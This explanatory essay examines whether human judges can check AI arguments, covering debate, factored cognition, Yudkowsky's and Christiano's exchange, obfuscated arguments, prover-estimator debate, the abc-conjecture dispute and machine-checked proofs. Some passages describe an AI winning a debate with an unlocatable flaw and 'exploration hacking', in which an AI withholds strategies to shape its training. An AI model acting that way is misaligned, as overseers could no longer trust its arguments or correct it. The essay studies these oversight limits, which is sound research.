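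The psychologist Susan Carey replied with an account of how children learn numbers. They first learn "one, two, three" as a list of words without much meaning. They can also mentally represent very small sets of objects, and they gradually match the first few words to these sets. By extending the pattern to the rest of the list, they arrive at number concepts they didn't have before. The words serve as placeholders until the children can give them meaning. Similarly, a judge who uses a term as a black box might come to understand it later by seeing how it behaves.

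The philosopher Georges Rey objected that children must already have been able to represent those numbers, or they couldn't have extended the pattern. On his view, Carey had explained how people come to use an ability they already possess. Carey answered that this makes the idea of "possessing" a concept empty, since nobody denies that children are born with the potential to develop the concepts they later have.

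Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor that learning can't increase what a mind could represent in principle, but for a different reason. They think human minds could already carry out any computation if given unlimited time and memory. Real minds, however, have limits. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time. It can't directly build a concept that needs six, but it can form two chunks of three symbols, name each chunk, and then combine the two names. It has then learned something it previously had no way of thinking.

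This is a good answer to Fodor if the mind is a kind of computer, which he also believed, and it is the part of the dispute that matters most for a judge. Nobody in the dispute denies that people end up with concepts they couldn't use before, so Fodor's argument gives no reason to stop teaching. But if a judge can't yet combine the ideas in a lemma, rewording it may not be enough, because the judge has to form the intermediate chunks first.

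### Skills that nobody can write down

Some of what an expert knows consists of skills rather than statements. In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth uses the term "cognitive primitives" for things a person's brain does in what feels like a single step. Most people can catch a ball without knowing how they work out where it will land, and a chess master can see at a glance that a position is promising. People develop such skills mostly by encountering many cases. They can't break a primitive into smaller tasks for other people, because they can't observe how they do it.

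Harth concludes that oversight protocols can either help the judge develop new primitives, which usually takes too long, or rely on the ones the judge already has. An expert judge starts with a better set, but the protocol can't add much to it.

Harth calls a related difficulty the translation problem. In factored cognition, workers can pass on what they learn only by writing it down. If a person's assistants spend 1,000 hours on a question, the person receives their written answer but none of the skill they built up. The assistants may also leave out the most useful thing they found because they don't know what the rest of the problem requires. Harth says that one of the central ideas in his essays probably began as a footnote.

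He gave 85% odds that Ought would never get a group of people to solve a textbook's hardest exercise this way if none of them knew the material and each had at most 30 minutes. He was guessing, based largely on how he thinks through problems.

In the early 1970s, Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published descriptions or other written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had built a working laser. Talking to a well-informed person who hadn't built one wasn't enough.

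One wire had to be short for the laser to work. Early builders got this right by copying a working design and didn't realise that the length mattered, so they couldn't have put it in an article even if they wanted to keep nothing secret. An AI that learns a skill from examples may be equally unable to tell a judge everything its skill depends on.

A judge doesn't have to know how to build the laser, though, to see whether it fires. When an outsider can test the result of a skill, the judge can check the result and ignore the method. The difficulty is greatest when the only evidence for a claim is that an expert can see it is true.

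### Problems that nobody asked about

Experts also notice things without being asked, as Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on one of Harth's essays. A programmer may work as if Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. This isn't quite true, but it does little harm to an experienced programmer, who will remember the exceptions when they matter. Seeing a file path, for example, reminds them that the two systems write paths differently.

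Byrnes compares this to a meeting where someone who tried an idea last week without success sits quietly until a colleague proposes it. He says factored cognition is like presenting a report at the meeting and then leaving. If something in the report becomes relevant an hour later, the person who would have noticed has gone. Harth agrees that this is a problem but thinks it might be solvable.

A judge who has just learned that Python code runs the same on both systems knows the rule but has nothing to remind them of its exceptions. The AI could list the exceptions, but the list might be very long, and the judge would have to remember the right one at the right moment. Debate handles this better than factored cognition because the opponent sees the whole exchange and can point out that the file path is an exception.

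### Whether checking needs only a few skills

Harth is more hopeful about debate than about factored cognition. In debate, an AI that already understands the argument chooses how to divide it, and he thinks a judge may need only a limited set of skills to follow any argument. Formal logic gives this idea some support. A formal proof applies a small number of rules many times. One rule is that B follows from A and "A implies B". A judge can check that a step follows this rule without knowing what A and B are about.

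Computers offer an even more extreme example. Rule and Piantadosi point out that some machines that can carry out any computation have fewer than two dozen rules. A patient person with enough paper could follow those rules to run any program without understanding what it was for. This would usually take an absurd amount of time, but debate avoids most of that by asking the judge to check only a disputed step. It is less clear whether rules can settle the steps that are disputed in an argument.

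A judge can usually take the parts of a mathematical proof separately. Element interactivity can be very high for someone trying to understand why a theorem is true, but a judge who only has to check one formal step can ignore nearly all of it. The judge still needs help to tell whether the definitions mean what mathematicians intend, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment showed. If the debaters agree on the definitions, the judge may need only a short list of skills.

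Suppose two AIs disagree about whether a shadow on a chest scan is a tumour, and one says the shadow's edge is irregular. The judge can learn the word "irregular" immediately but doesn't know how irregular a harmless shadow can be. Splitting the claim into smaller claims about the edge doesn't help, because judging each one takes experience with many scans, which logic can't replace.

The judge might acquire some of that skill faster than a doctor does, because software can show one unusual case after another, as it did for the Air Force technicians. At 20 seconds each, a judge could look at 500 scans with known diagnoses in under three hours. A test on new scans would then measure the judge's accuracy, which would need to be better than guessing on the difficult scans that two capable AIs might dispute. If it weren't, the judge could instead compare each AI's past readings with later biopsies.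 This requires little more than counting, but it means trusting a track record instead of judging the image.

Suppose two AIs are debating whether a bridge will open by June. One says that seven of the contractor's last ten projects finished late. The other replies that this bridge has a simpler design and that the steel has already arrived. With almost no prerequisites, a judge can understand all of these facts and check most of them. But the judge doesn't know how much each fact should change the odds, which depends on the other facts. The steel's arrival matters a great deal if late steel caused the earlier delays, but hardly at all if the contractor was short of workers.

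The AIs can help by finding similar projects and showing how often those finished on time, which reduces part of the question to arithmetic. But the AIs may still disagree about which projects are similar, and an experienced engineer might ask about something neither AI has mentioned, such as whether the river floods in spring.

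## When judging every step does not settle the whole

Suppose a judge learns every term in every lemma. If the judge correctly verifies that the lemmas are true and together imply the conclusion, the judge can't be wrong about the conclusion. But somebody has to choose the lemmas, and on a hard problem that may take understanding the judge lacks. A judge can also approve each step of a plan without seeing what the plan is for.

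### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a critique of iterated amplification, together with Paul Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined many copies of a clever agent that knows only arithmetic. Each copy works for one day before it is shut down, which is long enough to learn algebra. He asked how these copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks.

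The one-day limit comes from the training process. The AI learns by imitating people at work, and if each person had to work for a month, there would be too few examples.

The simplest methods, such as gradient descent, look at the slope of the network's error, which is how fast it changes as each of the network's internal numbers changes. A better method also allows for how the slope itself changes. The Hessian is a table of these changes with an entry for every pair of internal numbers, so a network with a million numbers has a table with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization never writes the table out. It only needs to know what the table does to one direction $v$ at a time, and it can estimate that from two slopes:

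$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla E(w + \varepsilon v) - \nabla E(w)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's current internal numbers, $E$ for its error, $\nabla E$ for the list of slopes and $\varepsilon$ for a very small number. The method finds a good adjustment by repeating this for several directions.

Yudkowsky picked Hessian-free optimization as his example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone use the idea in a design, the way people can think of a second derivative as acceleration. Someone who knows only algebra would have to learn calculus and linear algebra before this method, and no copy lives long enough to do that.

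Yudkowsky claimed that the copies couldn't invent the method unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a program that was itself intelligent. Even then, he argued, none of them could tell whether the method was being used for good or evil, because none of them would know what it was. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The man's answers may be fluent, but he can't use them to order the food he likes.

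The first claim matters less in debate, where an AI supplies the method and the judge only has to assess it. The second applies to any judge who sees only part of the work. Such a judge could correctly confirm that an AI had subtracted one list of slopes from another without knowing what the network was being trained to do. This gap may be easy to fix, since someone can ask what a network is for without having heard of the Hessian. But someone has to think to ask, and in Yudkowsky's example nobody sees the work as a whole.

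### Christiano's replies

Christiano said he had never argued that a system must be safe because its parts are. In his view, an AI becomes dangerous through particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever gets approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such optimization, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and then repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that his proposal would then have made no progress.

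On the first claim, he agreed that amplification could do no better than one person thinking for as long as they liked. But he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. He proposed settling the matter with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Hessian-free optimization was not a suitable task, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the AI of the time.

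These replies don't fully answer the second claim, because someone would still have to notice a harmful search that no single agent could see. Christiano hoped that a more capable overseer could notice it if it had some insight into the weaker agent's thinking. He considered that a hard problem and called the difficulties Yudkowsky raised legitimate, though he was more hopeful about solving them.

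### The alternating problem

Rafael Harth's essays suggest a reason Yudkowsky's copies might fail. Harth compares a person who thinks about a problem for a hundred years with a person who has an hour and a huge tree of assistants. Both split the problem into subquestions, which Harth thinks is how people solve hard problems anyway.

Someone with a hundred years can switch between asking and answering millions of times, changing their mind about what to ask as they go, whereas someone with an hour can do it only a few times, even if the assistants' answers are excellent. Harth calls this the alternating problem. Suppose someone needs to join a video call and has no microphone. She asks where she could get one, remembers that her phone has one built in, and then asks whether the call would work on her phone. That last question is the useful one, but she couldn't have asked it at the start.

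Harth thinks good answers plainly cover different shares of the distance to a solution, so ten or twenty of them will not solve every problem. A student who has to rewrite $1/(a+bi)$ as an ordinary complex number has almost finished after asking how to make the denominator real. In the proof about $T^2+T+I$, asking what "nilpotent" means is a small step. For Goldbach's conjecture, the unsolved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, asking about the gaps between primes probably brings the student no closer to a proof.

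He therefore assumes that an answer is more valuable to someone who already understands more of the problem. If $f(t)$ is a person's progress after $t$ questions, and each answer adds a share $c$ of the progress so far, then

$$f(t) = f(t-1) + c\,f(t-1),$$

which gives $f(t) = (1+c)^t$ if progress starts at 1.

Suppose the person with an hour asks her assistants 20 questions, and each answer increases her progress by half. By the end of the hour, her progress has multiplied by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. A lone thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each question, but spends just ten seconds on it, needs about 16,200 questions, or 45 hours, to reach the same point. After 100 hours, the lone thinker's progress is nearly 20,000 times what the first person's was after one hour.

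These values of $c$ are made up, and Harth says that progress on real problems is very uneven. The model also assumes that answers keep gaining value forever, which greatly favours whoever can keep thinking. Still, it shows why having few chances to ask could matter more than getting excellent answers.

The person with an hour could ask her assistants what to ask next. Harth doubts this would help enough, because finding the ideal questions is roughly as hard as solving the problem. Later in the hour she would also have to explain everything she had learned so far, and some of that might be a skill she couldn't put into words.

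### Harth's prediction

Harth gave 85% odds that Ought would never get newcomers to solve a textbook's hardest exercise in 30-minute pieces, even if people could go back to the same assistants and refer them to one another. Before writing the essays, he would have said 50% to 60%.

Ought doesn't seem to have published a successful attempt. It turned to building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. The prediction has therefore held so far, but this is only weak evidence for the alternating problem, because nobody appears to have seriously attempted the full task.

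One online commenter on the prediction also didn't expect a small group to succeed without extra tricks, and thought Ought had never expected it either. Ought had talked about much larger trees and about using software to split questions or reuse earlier answers. The commenter added that Ought chose such hard tasks because success would have supported a case for safety, so failure wouldn't prove that factored cognition can't work.

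Harth thinks debate largely avoids the alternating problem, because the AI that chooses the subquestions already understands the answer. He guessed that an idealised form of debate had about a 60% chance of working, but he was disheartened by research suggesting that an honest debater may not be able to tell which of its opponent's claims is false.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can locate.

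Suppose an AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. To defend the claim, the AI divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent has to say which of these ten claims is false. The AI then divides that range into ten, and so on.

The opponent can easily discover that the number isn't prime. If $p$ is a prime greater than 2, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by $p$ leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. This calculation doesn't reveal the factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run the same test on a 600-digit number almost instantly, but if that number is the product of two well-chosen primes, no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time.

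The opponent therefore knows that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but can only guess which. The chance of guessing right six times in a row is about one in a million, and it would take about 300 correct guesses to narrow the range to a single number. If a debater loses whenever it can't point to the flaw, the AI wins with a false claim. A judge who never made a mistake about a lemma would do no better, because they would never see the false one.

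In this example, the opponent can respond by teaching the judge the remainder test and using it as its own argument. The danger is greater when the opponent has no short argument to offer. An AI that has seen thousands of building projects may be right that a bridge will open late, but be unable to explain why in a series of steps. UK AISI thinks training by debate could be slow partly because learned hunches are hard to turn into deductive arguments.

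### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate in 2025. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but never has to say where the flaw is. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

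Imagine an argument with 100 steps, one of them false, and suppose neither AI knows which. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. If it treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so the prover hasn't established its conclusion. To improve its position, the prover has to find a step where 99% is wrong, and it doesn't know where to look either.

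The estimator could abuse this freedom, though. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the estimator gives each one 99%. Each estimate is only one point too low, an error that is hard to prove for any single step, but together they lower the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. With estimates of 99.9%, the figure would be 90%.

The protocol avoids this by assuming stability, which UK AISI describes as requiring that small changes in the probabilities not greatly affect the result. A long chain in which every step is essential doesn't meet this requirement, but an average of many pieces of evidence does, because lowering every estimate by one point lowers the average by only one point. The protocol may therefore suit a forecast based on many similar projects better than a long mathematical proof, unless the prover can find a more robust way to argue for the same theorem.

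UK AISI believes the protocol avoids the obfuscated arguments problem when this assumption holds, but doesn't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case from it. The theory is meant to show that good strategies exist and that the estimator needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover. Training also has to find those strategies, and the only evidence UK AISI gives that it can is that computers can quickly solve certain much simpler games, in which one player commits to a strategy first and all the strategies fit in a table.

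An AI might also deliberately avoid trying some strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and has several ideas for detecting it, but no reliable method. Even successful training is only meant to make the AI right in most cases, so UK AISI restricts its plan to settings where a few mistakes can't do much damage.

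The human judge still has to rule on the subclaim that ends the debate. As with the bridge, a newcomer may understand every word of it but not know whether 70% or 90% is closer.

### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

A dispute among mathematicians over the abc conjecture has lasted for years, even though it came down to one step. The conjecture is about whole numbers with $a + b = c$ and no common factor. Let $r$ be the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. For $5 + 27 = 32$, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so $r$ is 30 and $c$ is slightly larger, which is unusual. The conjecture is that for any power above 1, however close to 1, only finitely many such sums have $c$ greater than $r$ raised to that power.

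In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released four papers that he said proved the conjecture. They introduced a new subject, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, and relied on a great deal of his earlier work. He derives the crucial inequality, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, from Theorem 3.11. About five years later, Peter Woit of Columbia University noted in the blog post *Latest on abc* that Theorem 3.11 takes five and a half pages to state, while its proof essentially only refers the reader to the definitions and references. To check the corollary, a reader would have to work through nearly 500 pages of Mochizuki's papers or 350 pages of a colleague's version.

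Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then published a report arguing that the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 fails and that small changes can't repair it.

They reduced the step to a diagram of copies of the real number line, joined by rules for converting a number on one copy into a number on another. Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians examining the dispute, explains that two routes through this diagram give different answers. One leaves a number unchanged, while the other multiplies it by an average of square numbers, such as

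$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2}{3} = \frac{14}{3}.$$

It is as if one bank gave 14/3 times as many euros for a pound as another. Allowing for a mismatch this large would make the inequality too weak to prove the abc conjecture.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated objects as identical that his theory keeps separate. The theory links copies of arithmetic through only part of their structure. A simple example of such a link swaps 2 and 3 wherever they appear among a number's prime factors. This preserves multiplication, since $2 \times 2 = 4$ becomes $3 \times 3 = 9$, but not addition, since $1 + 1 = 2$ would become $1 + 1 = 3$. Anyone using this link has to remember which copy each number belongs to, and Mochizuki says his critics dropped labels that serve a similar purpose in his theory.

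### Whether the step needs the whole theory

To rule on Corollary 3.12, a judge has to know whether dropping the labels is harmless, which depends on how the rest of the theory uses them. According to Woit's post *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, Ivan Fesenko, a number theorist who supports Mochizuki, argued that people should ignore the sceptics because they hadn't studied the theory continuously for two years. That is about 4,000 hours of full-time work, and he was asking it of leading experts in the field.

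Woit asks why Fesenko didn't publish a clear technical refutation instead. The question is fair, because requiring two years of study would protect any wrong proof that was long enough. Scholze didn't think the missing detail could matter. A commenter on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* quotes him as writing in 2020 that there was no way anything like Mochizuki's approach could work. If Scholze is right, a judge can reject the proof without learning the whole theory, but the judge would first have to be sure that Scholze's simplified diagram kept everything important.

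A Kyoto journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. In a 2020 post also called *Latest on abc*, Woit points out that Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor. Scholze said at the time that his judgment hadn't changed, and the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya saw little change in mathematicians' opinion since 2018. A journal's approval is normally good evidence for an outsider, but here leading experts still publicly objected.

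The dispute has more than two sides. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki's theory needs many different versions of arithmetic, but that a key theorem behind it gives him no effective way to produce them. Joshi says his own theory provides them and includes Mochizuki's as a special case. Others have criticised Joshi's attempt too.

### The state of the dispute in 2026

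Project LANA is trying to write the disputed step in Lean. Its five core members include Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment; Kedlaya, who had tried for years to verify the proof; and Hoshi, who knows the theory well and took part in the 2018 discussions on Mochizuki's side. The group describes itself as neutral. One of its funders, Nobuo Kawakami, has also offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper that demonstrates an essential flaw in the theory.

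The group set out to examine one step but had to learn a good deal of the first three papers and of Mochizuki's earlier work, and it treated many results as black boxes. It began preparing in 2023. After five week-long or similarly intensive meetings between February 2025 and February 2026, the members could say clearly what they didn't understand. By then somewhat more than ten people were involved, but only a few knew the theory well.

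Part of the difficulty was the word "linked". Mochizuki's argument relies on certain objects being linked, which he explains through isomorphisms, or exact matches between the structures of two objects. But Project LANA points out that every pair of these objects has such a match, so saying that one exists adds nothing. A judge could learn the word and verify that the objects are linked without getting any closer to Corollary 3.12. Lean can't check the step until someone gives "linked" the more precise meaning the argument needs.

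The group eventually reduced the problem to a single equation. Mochizuki has two ways of matching one copy of the real line with another. One comes directly from the original numbers, and the other from a long reconstruction that involves some free choices. The group needs to show that the two agree for some choice. Its members believe that Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture, would then follow.

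Project LANA's interim report of July 2026 gave no final verdict. The project accepts that the two routes in Scholze and Stix's diagram conflict, and that correcting the mismatch would ruin the inequality. But it thinks Mochizuki's argument doesn't have to go through that diagram, because the argument compares two calculations made on the same side of the link. At the time of the report, the project had no proof that these calculations agree. It also says Scholze and Stix left out some of the free choices. Many of its members, but not all, think the original paper contains no proof that could be written in Lean.

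Woit reads the same report as support for the critics. In *Various and Sundry*, he writes that the group found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had put it, because Mochizuki says two things are the same and the group can see no argument for this. Both readings are partly right, since the gap is at the step the critics identified, but the group doesn't accept that the critics' diagram shows the step can't be repaired.

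Mochizuki has also turned to Lean. In October 2025 he was still attributing the criticism to mathematical misunderstandings, which he discusses at length in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025). Topaz later outlined the disputed logic in Lean, and Mochizuki's side used the outline to draft code for the missing part. According to Project LANA, that draft still contains many black boxes and isn't a complete proof. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification and includes a skeleton of the step to Corollary 3.12.

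Most mathematicians still regard the abc conjecture as open and Mochizuki's theory as flawed, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, and hardly any expert will now comment. If the side making a claim bears the burden of proof in a debate, a judge would have to rule against Mochizuki, since nobody outside his circle has been able to confirm the step. That ruling would mean only that he hasn't established his proof. To decide whether the missing equation is true, the judge would probably need to know as much as the people who have spent years trying to prove it.

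## What can be done when the chain is too long to teach

Almost nobody has the years needed to rule on Mochizuki's missing equation. Someone who needs a ruling on such an argument can look for a judge who already knows the subject, give part of the work to a computer or another AI, or accept less than a full ruling. Each option still leaves some work for a person.

| Option | What a person still has to do | Main cost | How it can fail |
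|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an expert judge | Learn the concepts the expert lacks | The time of a few scarce people | Nobody has the concepts, or all the experts share a mistake |
| Ask specialists to rule out answers | Recognise what belongs to their own field | Several times as many labels | It gives an average, not a ruling on one argument |
| Have a computer check the proof | Understand the statement and its definitions | Writing everything in a formal language | The statement means something else |
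| Give the judge a reference work | Find the right entries and apply them | Writing and testing the entries | The entries depend on too many others |
| Use an AI that people already trust | Decide whether the trust is justified | Testing the AI | It misses the same errors as the AI under judgment |
| Decline to rule | Notice that a question is out of range | Losing many correct rulings | The question looks familiar but isn't |

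### Judges who already know most of the chain

The chain of fourteen courses contained more than 2,400 hours of exercises. To finish it in 120 hours, a judge would have to know about 95% of it already. Such people are easy to find in an ordinary university subject. Once they have filled the gaps, they can rule on many arguments in that subject, which spreads the teaching time over many rulings.

They are much harder to find for research at the edge of a field. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its AI on First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In October the company announced that an AI had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s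 approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has kept it private while five physicists decide what to do with it. At an hour a page, each of them would need about 29 working weeks to read it once.

For some concepts there may be no expert at all. AlphaZero's chess ideas were new even to grandmasters.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that selecting and training judges will probably not be enough when AI systems research whether the next AI system is safe. A judge of that research might have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a model that researchers deliberately gave a fault apply to a different, more capable model. Experts disagree on such questions, and there is no agreed test for the right answer.

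Bowkis and colleagues also expect the AI's remaining mistakes to be hard to spot. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some errors may not resemble human ones, and some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. Experts can also share a mistaken belief. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, so a panel of the best of them would probably have ruled that it existed. Later experiments corrected that mistake, but nobody can safely test a dangerous AI by releasing it.

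This is a good argument against relying on expert judges alone. It is little help in estimating how far selection and training could go, because the paper asserts that human judgement is "fundamentally limited" without measuring the limit. It also applies less to mathematical steps, on which experts usually agree eventually.

There is a strong case for trying to teach judges anyway, since better judges would improve most of the other methods. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a task is still useful if people find each part easier to judge than the whole, and a judge with more background will find more of the parts easy. The Navy's 16-week course showed how much training can achieve in a narrow job. The paper also suggests a test in which researchers would choose tasks that specialists can judge and other people can't, give the other people different kinds of help, and see which kind brings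 their rulings closest to the specialists'.

### Specialists who only rule out answers

Suppose a patient's symptoms could come from heart disease, cancer, an infection or a nerve disorder. A cardiologist may be sure that the cause isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such answers to estimate how often an AI is right, even when no one person could answer the questions.

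For each question, they pick one option at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, they have the answer. If the specialist says no, they know that option is wrong and check whether the AI chose it.

Let $A$ be the AI's accuracy, and let $q$ be the share of the "no" questions on which the AI avoided the rejected option. When the AI is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to have rejected any of them, so it avoids the rejected one two thirds of the time. Therefore

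$$q = A + \tfrac{2}{3}(1 - A), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad A = 3q - 2.$$

If specialists reject one option on each of 300 four-option questions and the AI chose the rejected option on 30 of them, then $q$ is 0.9. The AI's estimated accuracy is 70%, because the 30 mistakes the specialists caught imply about 90 in total. With $K$ options, the estimated accuracy is $A = (K-1)q - (K-2)$.

A "no" contains less information than a correct answer, so the method needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many labels to match the precision of an answer key. That is 3.9 times as many for this AI, but 71 times if there are 16 options ($K = 16$) and the AI is right only 20% of the time ($A = 0.2$).

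In tests on existing question sets, the estimates of the AI's accuracy were close to those from the answer key when there were few options. On American medical exam questions, three runs using only "no" answers averaged 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On GPQA the average was 59.2%, compared with 59.5% from the key, although a single run had a standard error of about nine points. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from. It estimated the AI's accuracy at 10.8%, with a standard error of 16 points, compared with 19.4% from a sample of known answers.

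Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to combine several calls to an AI model. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three sets of questions, so the estimates can help improve an AI as well as measure it.

No specialists took part, however. The researchers generated every "no" from the known answers, so none was wrong. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula is sensitive to them. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and the specialist in the correct field wrongly says no to one question in ten. The estimate falls to about 82%, because some of the AI's correct answers then look like mistakes, and the formula counts each one three times. The method also assumes that every answer belongs to exactly one field, which isn't true of a disease that affects both the heart and the nerves.

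Even with perfect specialists, the result is an average over many questions. It could help a developer choose between two AI systems, but a judge can't use it to determine whether a particular merger would raise prices.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A judge who has a machine-checked proof can skip the prerequisites needed only for the proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that a theorem is correct if the code faithfully represents the problem and Lean, the language used in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, accepts the code. Someone still has to check that the code represents the problem, and this can go wrong even in simple arithmetic. For the natural numbers in Lean, $3 - 5$ is 0, because they include no negative numbers. A newcomer could therefore misread any formula that contains a minus sign.

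Advanced definitions are much harder to check. Peter Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces in 2012, and they helped him win a Fields Medal. Buzzard, Commelin and Massot wrote the definition in Lean in *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (2019). The final part is only about ten lines long, but it depends on a long chain of other concepts.

The chain starts with a ring, a collection of things one can add, subtract and multiply, such as the integers. A ring with a suitable notion of closeness is a topological ring, and one that meets a further condition is a Huber ring. A Huber ring together with a certain kind of smaller ring inside it is a Huber pair. Every Huber pair has an adic spectrum, a space whose points are ways of measuring the size of the ring's elements. Mathematicians glue these spaces together to make adic spaces. A perfectoid space is an adic space made from rings that satisfy a few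 more conditions.

Each step has other prerequisites besides the previous one. According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), writing the definition took months and thousands of lines of code. To be sure that the ten lines meant what Scholze meant, a judge would have to understand most of that material.

Buzzard and colleagues' definition also differs from the usual one in two places. In one of them, mathematicians have two descriptions of closeness in the adic spectrum and a theorem that they agree. The team used one description and left out the theorem because they expected its proof to take months to write in Lean. A reader therefore has to trust the theorem, or learn it, to know that the Lean definition is the standard one.

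The best way to test a definition is to try it on familiar examples, as the Liquid Tensor group did. But the team that defined perfectoid spaces in Lean had constructed only one example, the empty space. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Buzzard recalls that they couldn't attempt any of Scholze's serious theorems about perfectoid spaces because Lean lacked too many prerequisites.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

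A Lean proof can establish a theorem without showing that the written argument for it is sound. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose someone claims that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least $-1$, because it equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The polynomial is never negative there, but the factorisation is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the polynomial is 1 and the product is $-1$. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument in Lean, it returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it.

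Something similar seems to have happened with a much more important result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth flow can break down is a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof showing that such a flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time.

Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the Lean code don't match. To control one quantity in the proof, the paper uses four extra derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on), while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may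 have found two separate proofs.

So the theorem can be correct even if the paper contains mistakes, but a judge who learned the subject from the paper might be learning an argument that nobody has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, since the task is harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Their result doesn't rule out good translations of most ordinary texts.

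The statement of the theorem matters as well. OpenAI's solution includes an outside force acting on the fluid. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which draws on reporting by Scientific American, explains that the prize's official wording allows this, but mathematicians care more about the case without such a force. That case is still open. A judge who knew only that Lean had accepted a proof could easily think the AI had settled it.

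### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts, produced by an AI model it had not yet made public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, a reader has to check the proof as well as the statement.

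Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. This is a risk of using results as black boxes, because one false lemma can undermine everything that relies on it. OpenAI also corrected or clarified 14 other manuscripts, and said it had found the problems in its own review.

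Mathematicians' verdicts since then are mixed, and most come from people who have looked at only some of the papers. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems says that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". He already had most of the prerequisites, so the writing caused at least part of the difficulty.

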